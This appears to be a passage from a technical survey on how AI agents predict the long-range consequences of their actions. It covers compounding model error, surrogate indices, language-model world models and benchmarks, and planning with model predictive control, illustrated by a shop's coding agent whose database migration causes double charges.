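The simplest remedy is for the agent to predict, act, observe the result and start its next rollout from what it observed. In the last row of the table, an agent that measures the state to within 0.001 every ten steps keeps its error below 0.02 for as long as it continues measuring. *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion* (2026) applies the same idea to fluid flows by combining a model's forecasts with new measurements.

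In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models predict the same observation in text environments from different numbers of steps away. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, a step-by-step model scored 94.5 out of 100 for factual accuracy when it started one step before the target, and 73.7 when it started ten steps before.

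But the agent gets new observations only after it has acted, which is too late if the action deletes the only copy of something. The observations also have to contain relevant information. The database works normally between the migration and the double charge, so an agent that never checks the constraint would see nothing to correct its prediction.

Another remedy is to roll the model forward for only $k$ steps and let a value function estimate the rest:

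$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_k).$$

With 1,000 steps, no discounting, $e = 0.001$ and $k = 10$, the ten predicted rewards are off by at most 0.045 in total. The probabilities for the state at step 10 are off by at most 0.01, and the remaining rewards total at most 990, so this adds an error of at most 9.9. The total error is therefore at most about 10, plus any error in the value function itself, compared with at most 368 for the full rollout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that many practical methods keep their rollouts short because errors compound. Other methods train several models and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

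The arithmetic supports this method if the value function is good, but the method relies entirely on that function for everything beyond step $k$. The value function can miss consequences that the training reward leaves out, such as double charges that nobody penalised. The method helps an agent collect reward over long periods, but it does little to help the agent predict events after step $k$.

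### Training on errors many steps ahead

Ordinary training compares each one-step prediction with the recorded next state and gives every step equal weight. Developers can instead run the model on its own predictions for, say, 100 steps and penalise the error at the end. This trains the model to handle inputs that contain small errors from its earlier predictions. It also puts more weight on the steps that most affect the final state, which are the early steps if errors grow over time and the late steps if they fade.

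Li and colleagues retrained an existing model, ADM, on longer sequences of actions. ADM reads actions one at a time and predicts where they lead, and its developers had trained it on at most three steps. For a simulated walking humanoid, retraining on up to 100 steps cut the error at 100 steps from 0.78 to 0.30 and the error at 200 steps from 0.89 to 0.35, but raised the one-step error from 0.14 to 0.34.

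Training a model on its own rollouts does not always make its predictions more accurate. *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion* reports little or no gain for fluid flows. In its turbulence test, the model trained this way had 1.5 to 1.7 times the error of the one-step model over the first ten steps. Later, their errors were about equal because neither forecast resembled the actual flow much.

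*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to train models that predict from only the latest observation. It studies linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current values plus noise. If the observation shows the full state, one-step training makes the best use of the data. Training the same model on multi-step errors does worse because each target includes noise from several steps. Training a separate direct predictor for every future step does worst because there is more to learn as the horizon grows.

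When part of the state is hidden, the order reverses. The one-step model now has a bias that more data can't remove, and the rollout repeats it. In one of their examples, the model sees only one of two variables, with noise. Disturbances in the real system eventually shrink to 0.9 of their size each step, but the model learns a factor of 0.99, so old values affect its predictions for far too long. A coding agent is usually in this position because it sees only part of the shop's systems. Giving the model a record of past observations might remove much of the bias.

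### Jumping to the distant state

A model can also predict the final state directly, without predicting the steps in between. Li and colleagues built one that compresses a sequence of actions into a single list of numbers and predicts the final state from that list and the starting state. The model never uses its own predictions as inputs, so errors can't compound. However, the combined effect of 100 actions is harder to learn than the effect of one.

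Li and colleagues compared direct prediction with ADM as published and with MoSim, a simulator with some physics built in. On the humanoid, with actions mostly from a skilled controller, the squared error at 100 steps was 5.8 for direct prediction, 17.5 for MoSim and 49.5 for ADM. On the same kind of data, MoSim's 200-step rollouts broke down numerically in three of the four environments. But with random actions, MoSim predicted a running cheetah 200 steps ahead better than the direct model did (0.32 against 0.51), so a step-by-step model with the right structure can be as accurate even 200 steps ahead. Direct prediction also needs training at the right range. A version trained on up to 50 steps became very inaccurate soon after step 50. The study tested prediction in deterministic simulators and did not test whether an agent acts better with such a model.

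The main drawback of direct prediction for foreseeing harm is that it leaves out the events leading to the outcome. A direct predictor might correctly predict an angry customer in week two without showing the agent that a constraint was involved.

Wang and colleagues keep the events without the rollout. Their language model first summarises the history as a text description of the current state. In one pass, it then lists the changes that each planned action will cause, and an ordinary program applies the list to the description. Whatever the list leaves out stays as it was. They tested this in ScienceWorld, in text adventure games from a collection called Jericho, and in CEO-Bench, a simulated company:

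| Method | ScienceWorld, 1 step | 10 steps | CEO-Bench, 1 step | 10 steps | Jericho score error, 1 step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, from the raw history | 94.5 | 73.7 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 0.22 | 4.69 |
| Direct, from the raw history | 97.0 | 79.6 | 89.0 | 74.8 | 0.25 | 3.07 |
| Step by step, from the summary | 93.3 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 72.2 | 2.59 | 4.07 |
| Direct, from the summary | 91.5 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 78.5 | 1.93 | 2.74 |
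| List of changes, from the summary | 96.4 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 81.7 | 1.28 | 2.20 |

Higher is better except in the last two columns, which give the average error in the predicted game score. The list of changes does best at the longest horizons, but rollouts do not explain all the differences in the table. In ScienceWorld, a step-by-step model with a good summary beats a direct model without one at ten steps. In Jericho, stepping through the raw history gives the smallest score error at one step, by a narrow margin, and at five steps. With matched training on CEO-Bench, switching from step-by-step prediction to the list raised the average score by 3.1 points, and extra rewards during training added another 2.5.

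To test how an error affects later predictions, Wang and colleagues added a false loss of $5,000 a week to the company's description. The step-by-step model dropped 8 points at one step and 12 at ten, while the full list-of-changes model dropped 3 points at one step and almost none at ten. Compounding can't explain the whole difference, because the models' drops already differed by 5 points at one step, where each model makes only a single prediction.

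The test most relevant to agents measured whether the models' predictions responded to actions. Wang and colleagues continued the same company history with different strategies, such as aggressive growth or cost cutting, and checked whether each prediction was closer to the outcome of its own strategy than to the others. They corrected for how well a forecast that ignored the strategy would do. The list-of-changes model passed by a small but statistically clear margin. Both models that worked from the raw history scored below zero, although their predictions were reasonably accurate. Versions of the list-of-changes model trained with less complete rewards also showed no clear effect, so the format alone was not enough to make the model respond to actions.

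### Predicting how often instead of when

Sometimes an agent needs to know only how much of the future will be spent in a bad state. A model of long-run occupancy predicts this share directly, with the usual discount on later steps. From starting state $s$, the occupancy of a state $x$ is

$$d_s(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = x \mid s_0 = s).$$

It also obeys a simple rule, where $\mathbf{1}[s = x]$ is 1 if the current state is $x$ and 0 otherwise:

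$$d_s(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[s = x] + \gamma\, E[d_{s'}(x)].$$

The occupancy from the current state is a small weight on that state plus the discounted average of the occupancies from the possible next states. A model can therefore learn occupancy from single recorded steps, much as an agent learns a value function. Peter Dayan introduced the idea in 1993 as the successor representation.

With a week as one step, the occupancy of "stores a duplicate invoice" is zero while the constraint is in force. Once the constraint is gone, it is about 0.35, or about 18 weeks a year, if nobody intervenes. A value function would not show these duplicates unless the reward penalised them, but an occupancy model includes them as long as the state records them. The occupancy model does not give the order of events, and its predictions hold only for the policy the agent follows afterwards.

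It also does not eliminate compounding error. In Lobel and Parr's two-state example with $e = 0.001$, the occupancy implied by the faulty model is off by 9 percentage points at $\gamma = 0.99$ and by 50 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

### Outcomes that take years

Some consequences take too long to wait for. If the shop's agent redesigns the checkout page, the owner may care about customers' spending over the next two years, but she has to decide this month whether to use it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two sets of data for such cases. A short trial shows how the change affects early indicators, and older records show how the same indicators relate to the long-term outcome.

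Let $S$ be the early indicators, $X$ the customer's background and $Y$ the late outcome. The surrogate index is the late outcome that the older records would lead us to expect:

$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x].$$

The predicted long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the two arms of the trial. Suppose that in the older records each extra visit in the first month is associated with $3 more spending over two years, and each complaint is associated with $20 less. If the new page adds two visits and 0.1 complaints per customer, the predicted effect is $2 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 20 = 4$ dollars per customer.

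This requires three assumptions. The trial must be free of confounding, which randomisation ensures. The relation between early and late outcomes must be the same in both sets of data. The third assumption, surrogacy, is the hardest to satisfy. Once we have the early indicators and the background, knowing whether a customer saw the new page must not improve our prediction of the late outcome. If the page also annoys customers in a way that affects neither visits nor complaints, the index doesn't capture that effect.

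Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's later results, built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places, and asked how many quarters of early data they would have needed to estimate the nine-year effect. The naive estimate is based on the assumption that the early effect on employment will last.

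| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index was close to the true value, while the naive estimate was almost twice the true value because the programme's effect was largest early on. With only one or two quarters, the index was far too low. The nine-year average includes those six quarters, which makes predicting it somewhat easier.

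With six quarters of data, a direct check found no sign that surrogacy failed, but it found a small, statistically clear difference between Riverside and the other places, so not all the assumptions held. Without surrogacy, the same data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the precise answer comes mostly from that assumption. Outside this kind of test, nobody has the later results to check the answer against.

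The index can also guide decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after the first month, the index's estimates of a treatment's effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Rewarding an AI agent for early results could fail in the same way.

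### When early signs mislead

In the 1980s, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were associated with a higher risk of sudden death, and that certain drugs suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. It randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the early indicator, suppression, was as favourable as possible. According to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo.

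A surrogate index based on heartbeats would have predicted that the drugs would help. The drugs must have affected survival through some route other than the one doctors were monitoring, but the trial did not establish which. Records of heartbeats and deaths among untreated patients could not have revealed that route, however many there were. Passing tests were a similarly misleading surrogate in the shop's migration, which caused damage through a constraint that no test covered.

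Surrogacy can fail even if the whole effect passes through the early indicators. For example, people with more free time use a service more now and stay with it longer, so the records overstate how much extra use would increase retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that a change might then raise early engagement but lower long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes an extension to handle such hidden confounders.

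*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants considered such reversals rare and found it hard to improve on the simplest predictor, the early effect on the same measure. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), also based on 200 Netflix tests, concludes that faster testing is worth the lost reliability. However, two months is a short time, and most changes to a website can do little lasting damage.

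They saw more risk of a reversal in certain pricing experiments, in games that drive players away by getting more money out of them, and in changes to how a platform judges the quality or relevance of content. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment.

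### Which errors a causal model can reduce

When an agent's long-range predictions fail, its builder has to find out why before choosing a remedy. In a software environment, one test is to restore the same snapshot twice and run the same actions each time. If the two outcomes differ, noise or tiny differences in timing are causing the difference, and the agent can predict only probabilities. If the outcomes match each other but not the model's prediction, the model is wrong or is missing part of the state.

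Causal structure helps when the model mispredicts the effects of actions. In the restart example, a model trained on logs that omit the load predicts a 36.5% risk of an outage after each restart, but the true risk when restarting every night is 22.5%. Over thirty nights, if load varies independently from night to night, the model predicts about 11 outages instead of about 7. Averaging more rollouts does not help, because every rollout has the same bias. Multi-step training and direct prediction don't help either, because they learn from outcomes that followed the same operators' choices. To correct the bias, the builder needs either a record of the load or data from restarts made at random times.

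Modeling mechanisms separately also helps when conditions change, because the agent can replace the mechanism that changed and run the rollout again. A direct predictor or an occupancy model has no separate mechanism to replace, so the builder must weigh resistance to compounding error against the ability to adapt. Wang and colleagues' list of changes preserves the intermediate steps, but they have tested it over only 10 to 20 steps.

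A causal model can reduce the error at each step of a prediction, but it cannot remove noise, supply a starting state that the agent failed to observe, or make a chaotic system predictable in detail. How much further ahead the agent can predict depends on how errors accumulate in the system. If a better causal structure makes each step's error ten times smaller, the agent can predict ten times as far ahead with the same accuracy when errors simply add up, but only about 24 steps further when they grow by 10% a step.

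## Using a language model to predict consequences

Developers could also ask the language model inside the shop's coding agent what a migration will do, which takes far less work than training a predictor from scratch. The answer may be right about databases in general but wrong about this shop, because no manual describes its billing service.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys "text world models", which predict the next state as text, such as a web page, the output of a command or a customer's reply.

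To get one by prompting, developers leave the language model unchanged and give it the current state, the proposed action and perhaps some worked examples or documentation. For the shop, the prompt might contain the table definitions, the migration script and a request to list everything the script will change. To get one by fine-tuning, developers continue the model's training on recorded transitions $(s, a, s')$, adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to maximise

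$$\sum_{(s,a,s')} \log P_\theta(s' \mid s, a).$$

This maximizes the probability of the states that actually followed. The shop would need records of many migrations, with the state of the database before and after each one.

Developers must also decide whether the model predicts the whole next state or only what changes. A click may alter only a few elements of a web page with thousands of words of text, so predicting just the change saves effort. But the survey cites a study of web agents in which free-text descriptions of changes lost their value fastest as plans grew longer. In the ScienceWorld and CEO-Bench tests, by contrast, the list of changes did best at long horizons.

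*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a record of actions and observations can train a language model both to choose the next action and to predict the next observation. This is convenient, but it can also lead the model to treat its own action as evidence, as in the example of the prize and the frog.

### What text can teach about interventions

A language model can learn from text what interventions do because, as Lampinen and colleagues argued, so much text describes interventions. The model can also help identify a variable that the logs omit. In the restart example, a model that has learned how operators work might predict that they mostly restart busy servers.

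The model still could not work out the true risk of a restart, because no manual covers how often this company's servers are busy or how they behave when busy. Fine-tuning the model on the company's logs would improve its predictions of further log entries but would not correct its estimate of that risk, because the logs omit the load.

### Recalled facts and unfamiliar systems

A language model that correctly answers whether smoking causes cancer may only be repeating a sentence from its training text. Tests of causal reasoning therefore need systems that cannot have appeared in that text. An early benchmark, CLadder (Jin and colleagues, 2023), covered questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. It also introduced CausalCoT, a prompt that instructs the model to write down the causal graph, classify the question and collect the relevant data before answering.

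Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested that prompt in *CounterBench* on 1,200 counterfactual questions whose variables have invented names such as "Ziklo". Each question describes a chain of five to nine events, some of which need two causes together, and asks whether the last event would still occur if an earlier one had not. Half of the correct answers are yes, so guessing would score about 50%. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o answered 52.8% correctly, and several models gave the same answer to almost every question. CausalCoT raised GPT-4o's score to 75.8%. In 86% of the remaining errors, the model identified the causal links correctly but made a mistake in working out their consequences. Another prompt, which made models check their steps and go back when one failed, raised several models' scores to nearly 90%. These models from 2024 could therefore often do the reasoning when a prompt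 laid out the steps.

Models from 2026 do much better on questions of this kind when they can gather data. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on simulated systems whose causal structure was hidden from them. The models could request observations or set variables and observe the effects. On simple questions about a named cause and effect, nine of the 17 reached at least 96% with at least one version of the agent software. On harder tasks, such as choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94%. Without data, it got 49% on a larger set of such tasks, so recalled facts and lucky guesses probably explain only part of its success.

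In the other half of *ACED*, the agent must decide for itself what to test. A production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has started to perform badly, and the agent has 15 experiments to find a repair. It can adjust about 25 controls. Some act on the hidden cause, while others only relieve a symptom, do harm or have no effect. The controls have realistic names, but their roles are random, so knowledge of real greenhouses does not help. Chen and colleagues accept a solution if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known repair and the agent explains the mechanism correctly. GPT-6 Astra managed this in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

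Because every experiment runs on a known system, they could also trace how far each investigation got. The figures are percentages of cases in each model's first run:

| Model | Tested a relevant control by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a working repair | Recommended one | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
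| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models when the question named the relevant variables, but it almost never repaired a system. The GPT-6 models usually found a relevant control but often missed the right dose or a second control that also had to change. When there were two independent causes, no model found a full repair in more than 6% of cases.

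A short script found a working repair in about 51% of cases by ranking the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then testing them. The best language model found one in 53%. The script had the advantage of keeping all its data, while the agents had to rely on their own notes from one turn to the next. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its rate of accepted solutions rose from 41% to 56%. The random roles also make the test harder than most real repairs, where the manual is usually right, but a fault that no manual describes, like the shop's double charge, is closer to the test conditions.

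Open-ended questions about the distant future are harder to mark. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Another language model marked the answers, and GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6 out of 100. Half of the score depends on whether the answer's own text supports each of its causal links, and half on how well the answer covers the mechanisms and limits the question calls for. A coherent but false answer could therefore score well, so the scores measure the quality of explanations more than the accuracy of predictions.

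### Simulating text, web and computer environments

When the environment is a program, researchers can compare each prediction with what happens. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for household tasks (ALFWorld), school science experiments (ScienceWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online store (WebShop) and the replies of software tools (StableToolBench). They prompted several large models and fine-tuned two small ones on tens of thousands of recorded episodes, or for the tools, 160,000 single exchanges. The table gives the percentage of next states that a model predicted exactly.

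| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Exact matching is strict, because it counts a prediction as wrong if it describes the right state in different words. Even so, a small model with records of the environment beat a much larger one without them in every case. The training data also avoid the problem of hidden causes, because GPT-4o chose the recorded actions using only text that the world model also receives.

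Li and colleagues let agents complete whole tasks inside the fine-tuned model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In ScienceWorld, the agents' average success was 45% when they worked in the real environment and 41% when they replayed actions chosen inside the model. In WebShop, the figures were 30% and 20%. The researchers did not publish accuracy by number of steps, but if errors were independent, the chance of ten exact predictions in a row would be 87% in ScienceWorld and 10% in WebShop. The agents kept a larger share of their success than that, presumably because many errors concern details that don't matter for the task.

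WebShop is hard to simulate mainly because no model can work out which products a real search will return. GPT-4o's replayed actions succeeded only 56% as often as its actions in the real store, but almost as often when the simulation started from real search results. The variety of agents in the training data also mattered. When a ScienceWorld model had learned only from GPT-4o's behaviour, the replayed actions of the weaker GPT-4o mini succeeded 49% as often as its real ones. Training on the same number of episodes from four different agents raised this to 81%. An agent considering an unusual action has the same problem as GPT-4o mini, because the records contain little about where that action leads.

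Accuracy on familiar sequences does not guarantee a coherent world model either. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained sequence models on directions from taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always produced valid turns, but the map implied by their predictions contained streets that do not exist, and their routes often failed when detours forced them off the usual path. A detour is a small intervention that takes the model where ordinary drivers would not have chosen to go. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues, similarly describes a model that predicted planets' orbits well without having learned the law of gravity.

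*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared short predictions with long ones on real websites and desktop programs. In the short test, a model was given a screen and an action and had to pick the true next screen from two candidates. In the long test, it had to write a plan for a whole task, and another model checked the plan against a tutorial.

| Model | Picks the next screen | Plans a whole task | Plans it with the tutorial |
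|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 50% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 65% | 95% |

Mei and colleagues conclude that language models predict immediate changes well but do worse over long horizons. The two columns are hard to compare, though, because a guess would be right half the time on the first test and almost never on the second. The scores in the last column are also inflated, because the tutorial given to the model is the kind of document the checker uses as its standard. They still suggest that many failures came from missing facts about a particular program, such as where a menu is, and that documentation can supply those facts. When agents used the predictions to choose actions, looking further ahead stopped helping after about two steps without tutorials and about three with them.

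### When other people act too

In all these environments, nothing happens unless the agent acts. But in the shop, customers place orders, the billing team changes its service and other engineers run migrations. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models in two settings where others also act, the board game Diplomacy and the prediction market Polymarket.

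In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write orders in secret, and all orders take effect at the same time. The rules involve no chance, so a program can calculate the next board exactly from the current board and every player's orders. Ni and colleagues asked models to predict the next board in records of human games played without negotiation, once given every player's orders and once given only the agent's own. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 20,000 or 320,000 transitions and prompted two GPT-6 models at low reasoning effort.

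| Predictor | Every player's orders | Own orders only | Own orders only, movement turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 20,000 transitions | 65.1% | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 320,000 transitions | 93.8% | 24.4% | 1.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.5% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| Every given order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Exact rules, with DipNet's predicted orders for the others | 100% | 24.7% | 0.1% |

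Fine-tuning taught the models the rules, and text pretraining helped. Given every player's orders, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 transitions got 59.7% of boards completely right if it had first been pretrained on text, and only 32.0% if it had not. Accuracy fell sharply without the other players' orders, and neither larger models nor more data prevented this. Models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters all got between 20% and 21% of boards right. In movement turns, where the players' orders conflict, no model did better than a rule that carries out the agent's own orders and leaves everyone else in place.

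The last row of the table shows why. There, DipNet, a program that imitates human players, predicted the other players' orders, and the exact rules of the game determined the resulting board. Even so, only a quarter of the boards were right, because DipNet predicted fewer than half of the individual orders correctly. Predicting the exact board is a severe test because every order must be right. If the other players give 20 orders and a model predicts each with 90% accuracy, it gets all of them right only 12% of the time. Nobody knows how well an ideal predictor would do, so a score of 20.8% does not mean that the model is far from the best possible.

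Several attempts to improve the predictions had little effect. When Ni and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model to write down the other players' orders before predicting the board, its score rose from 20.8% to 22.9%. In games with negotiation, giving a smaller fine-tuned model the agent's messages did not improve its predictions of the board.

The missing orders made predictions even less accurate over several turns. After five turns of predicting from its own earlier predictions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 94 out of 100 for the positions of individual units when it received every player's orders at each turn, and 55 when it received only its own orders.

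### Changing the agent's orders

To choose between actions, an agent needs to know what difference its own action makes. Ni and colleagues replaced one player's orders, kept everyone else's real orders and calculated the resulting board. In cases where the replacement made no difference, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model still predicted a change 59.6% of the time when it was given only that player's orders, and 29.4% of the time when it was given everyone's.

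Not all of the 59.6% are mistakes about the rules, since the new orders might have mattered if the other players had moved as the model expected. The model can also wrongly predict that the other players will move differently when the agent's orders change. Orders are secret, so changing one cannot affect what the others do that turn. But in the records, a player's order may be evidence about the situation, and so about the others' plans. A model that has learned this association will wrongly predict that changing the order changes the plans, much as a model of the operators' logs treats its own restart as a sign of high load.

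GPT-6-Sol did worse with more information, predicting a false change in 40.4% of cases when given its own orders and in 83.3% when given every player's. Part of this comes from inconsistency. When Ni and colleagues repeated 17 prompts that contained every player's orders, the model predicted the same changes each time for only three.

Errors of this kind make plans look better than they are. In another experiment, DipNet chose the agent's orders for ten turns, and a game counted as a success if the agent kept at least as many supply centres as it started with. The agent succeeded in 65% of real games. In games simulated by the 8-billion-parameter model, which received only the agent's orders, it appeared to succeed 82.8% of the time. When the orders from those simulated games were replayed against real opponents, they succeeded only 42.2% of the time, about half the simulated rate. Some of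 the shortfall from 65% arises because replayed orders cannot adapt when the board develops differently.

The model was still useful for training. A new player that learned from 1,000 real games succeeded 47.5% of the time. Adding 1,000 simulated games raised this to 53.5%, almost the same as adding 1,000 real ones (54.0%).

### Prices on Polymarket

On Polymarket, people trade shares whose price reflects the probability of a future event. Here the models had to predict whether a price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. The records don't fully determine the answer, because they omit waiting offers that also affect the price. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model was right in 65.5% of cases when given every trader's orders and 60.2% when given only the agent's. GPT-6-Sol reached 54.6% and 48.5%, respectively. A conventional statistical method, trained on 34 times as much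 data as the fine-tuned model, reached 68.8% and 61.4%.

The gap is smaller than in Diplomacy because Ni and colleagues mostly tested moments when the agent had just placed a large order, which may move the price by itself. Giving the 1.7-billion-parameter model the other traders' orders added only about one percentage point at those moments, but about 22 points when the agent did nothing. More training data improved predictions both with and without those orders. But in hours when others traded actively, the gap between the two grew from 3 points to 10 as the training set grew from 5,000 to 320,000 transitions, because the model learned more about how prices respond to orders than about which orders traders would place.

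The prompted models did better than the fine-tuned models in one test on Polymarket. Ni and colleagues reversed the agent's orders, so that purchases became sales, and checked whether the predicted price moved the way prices usually move after such trades. GPT-6-Luna got the direction right in 94% of cases and GPT-6-Sol in 84%, but the fine-tuned models did so in only 52%, often because they predicted almost no response. Language models can easily learn from text that buying tends to raise a price. The test compared predictions with average movements in the records, which do not prove what any single order would have caused. Still, the fine-tuned models did worse at predicting the effect of a change in the agent's own action even though they forecast prices best, so a developer cannot choose a model for planning by its forecasting accuracy.

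### Predicting a range of responses

In a world with other actors, an accurate model of the rules does only half of the work. Let $h$ be the history, $a$ the agent's action, $b$ the others' actions and $o$ the outcome. When everybody moves at the same time and in secret, as in Diplomacy,

$$P(o \mid h, do(a)) = \sum_b P(b \mid h)\,P(o \mid h, a, b).$$

The first factor describes what the others are likely to do, and the agent has to learn it from their past behaviour or by asking them. The second factor comes from the rules.

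An agent needs to consider the range of responses others might make and how likely each one is. Suppose an attack gains one supply centre if a neighbour's army moves away, which happens 60% of the time, and loses two if the army stays. An agent that considers only the most likely response expects to gain a centre, so it attacks. But on average the attack loses $0.4 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.2$ centres, so the agent should hold its position.

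After the first turn, the others see what the agent did and respond. The agent then needs a distribution over their responses to each of its possible moves, which a forecast of their present plans does not provide. In the shop, a perfect model of PostgreSQL predicts what the database will do with a repeated request once the constraint is gone. But whether requests become more frequent depends on the billing team, which might make its service retry more aggressively after the first few timeouts. The agent could learn how likely that is by asking the team before running the migration.

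## Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes

An agent that can predict outcomes usually chooses its actions in a loop. It proposes several actions, predicts the outcome of each and scores those outcomes against its goal. It then carries out the action with the best score, observes what happens, corrects its expectations and starts again. For the migration, the agent might consider running the script as written, running a version that recreates the constraint, trying the script on a copy of the database, or asking the billing team about repeated requests. If the database ends up with one constraint fewer than the agent predicted, the agent can restore the missing one the same day.

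Control engineers call this loop model predictive control. The agent may predict a long sequence of actions, but it carries out only the first before predicting again.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, adapt the loop to language-model agents. At each step, a language model proposes up to eight actions, predicts the environment's reply to each, and gives each prediction a cost $C_k$ from 0 to 100. The cost is high if the action seems risky or brings the goal no closer. Each candidate then receives the weight

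$$w_k = \frac{e^{-C_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j/\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda = 10$, costs of 20, 25 and 40 give weights of 57%, 35% and 8%, so a candidate that looks slightly worse is still considered. In a final call, the language model receives the predictions and weights, and either picks a candidate or writes a new action. It picked a candidate with the highest weight in about four out of five decisions.

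Lu and colleagues prove that the chosen action's true cost exceeds that of the best possible action, on average, by at most

$$\text{selection gap} + \text{coverage gap} + 2\epsilon + \lambda \ln N.$$

The selection gap is the difference between the final choice and the weighted average of the candidates. The coverage gap is how much better the best possible action is than the best candidate. The largest error in any candidate's predicted cost is $\epsilon$, and $N$ is the number of candidates. With eight candidates and $\lambda = 10$, the last term alone is 21 points out of 100, so the bound is weak. It is useful because it separates the ways the loop can fail. Better predictions reduce only $\epsilon$. If the agent never considers recreating the constraint, even perfect predictions only help it choose among its other candidates.

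### Why the chosen action tends to disappoint

Suppose a predictor is right on average about every candidate. Its prediction for the action the agent chooses will still tend to be too high. Let $v_k$ be the true value of candidate $k$ and $\hat v_k$ the prediction, with an error that averages zero. If $k^*$ is the candidate with the highest prediction, then

$$E[\hat v_{k^*}] = E[\max_k \hat v_k] \ge \max_k E[\hat v_k] = \max_k v_k \ge E[v_{k^*}].$$

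The candidate with the best predicted outcome may be good, but it often ranks first partly because the predictor overestimated it. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

For example, suppose an agent can do a job in a familiar way worth 10 points, which it predicts exactly, or in any of five unfamiliar ways, each actually worth 8. Its predictions for the unfamiliar ways have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. On average, the best-looking of the five appears to be worth 11.5 points. In 77% of cases, at least one of them looks better than the familiar way, and the agent loses two points by choosing it. With ten unfamiliar ways, this happens in 95% of cases. Even without this kind of selection, simulated plans in Diplomacy looked twice as successful as they were. Real records make the problem worse because they contain the least data about actions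 people rarely take, so the loop favours the actions whose outcomes are predicted least accurately.

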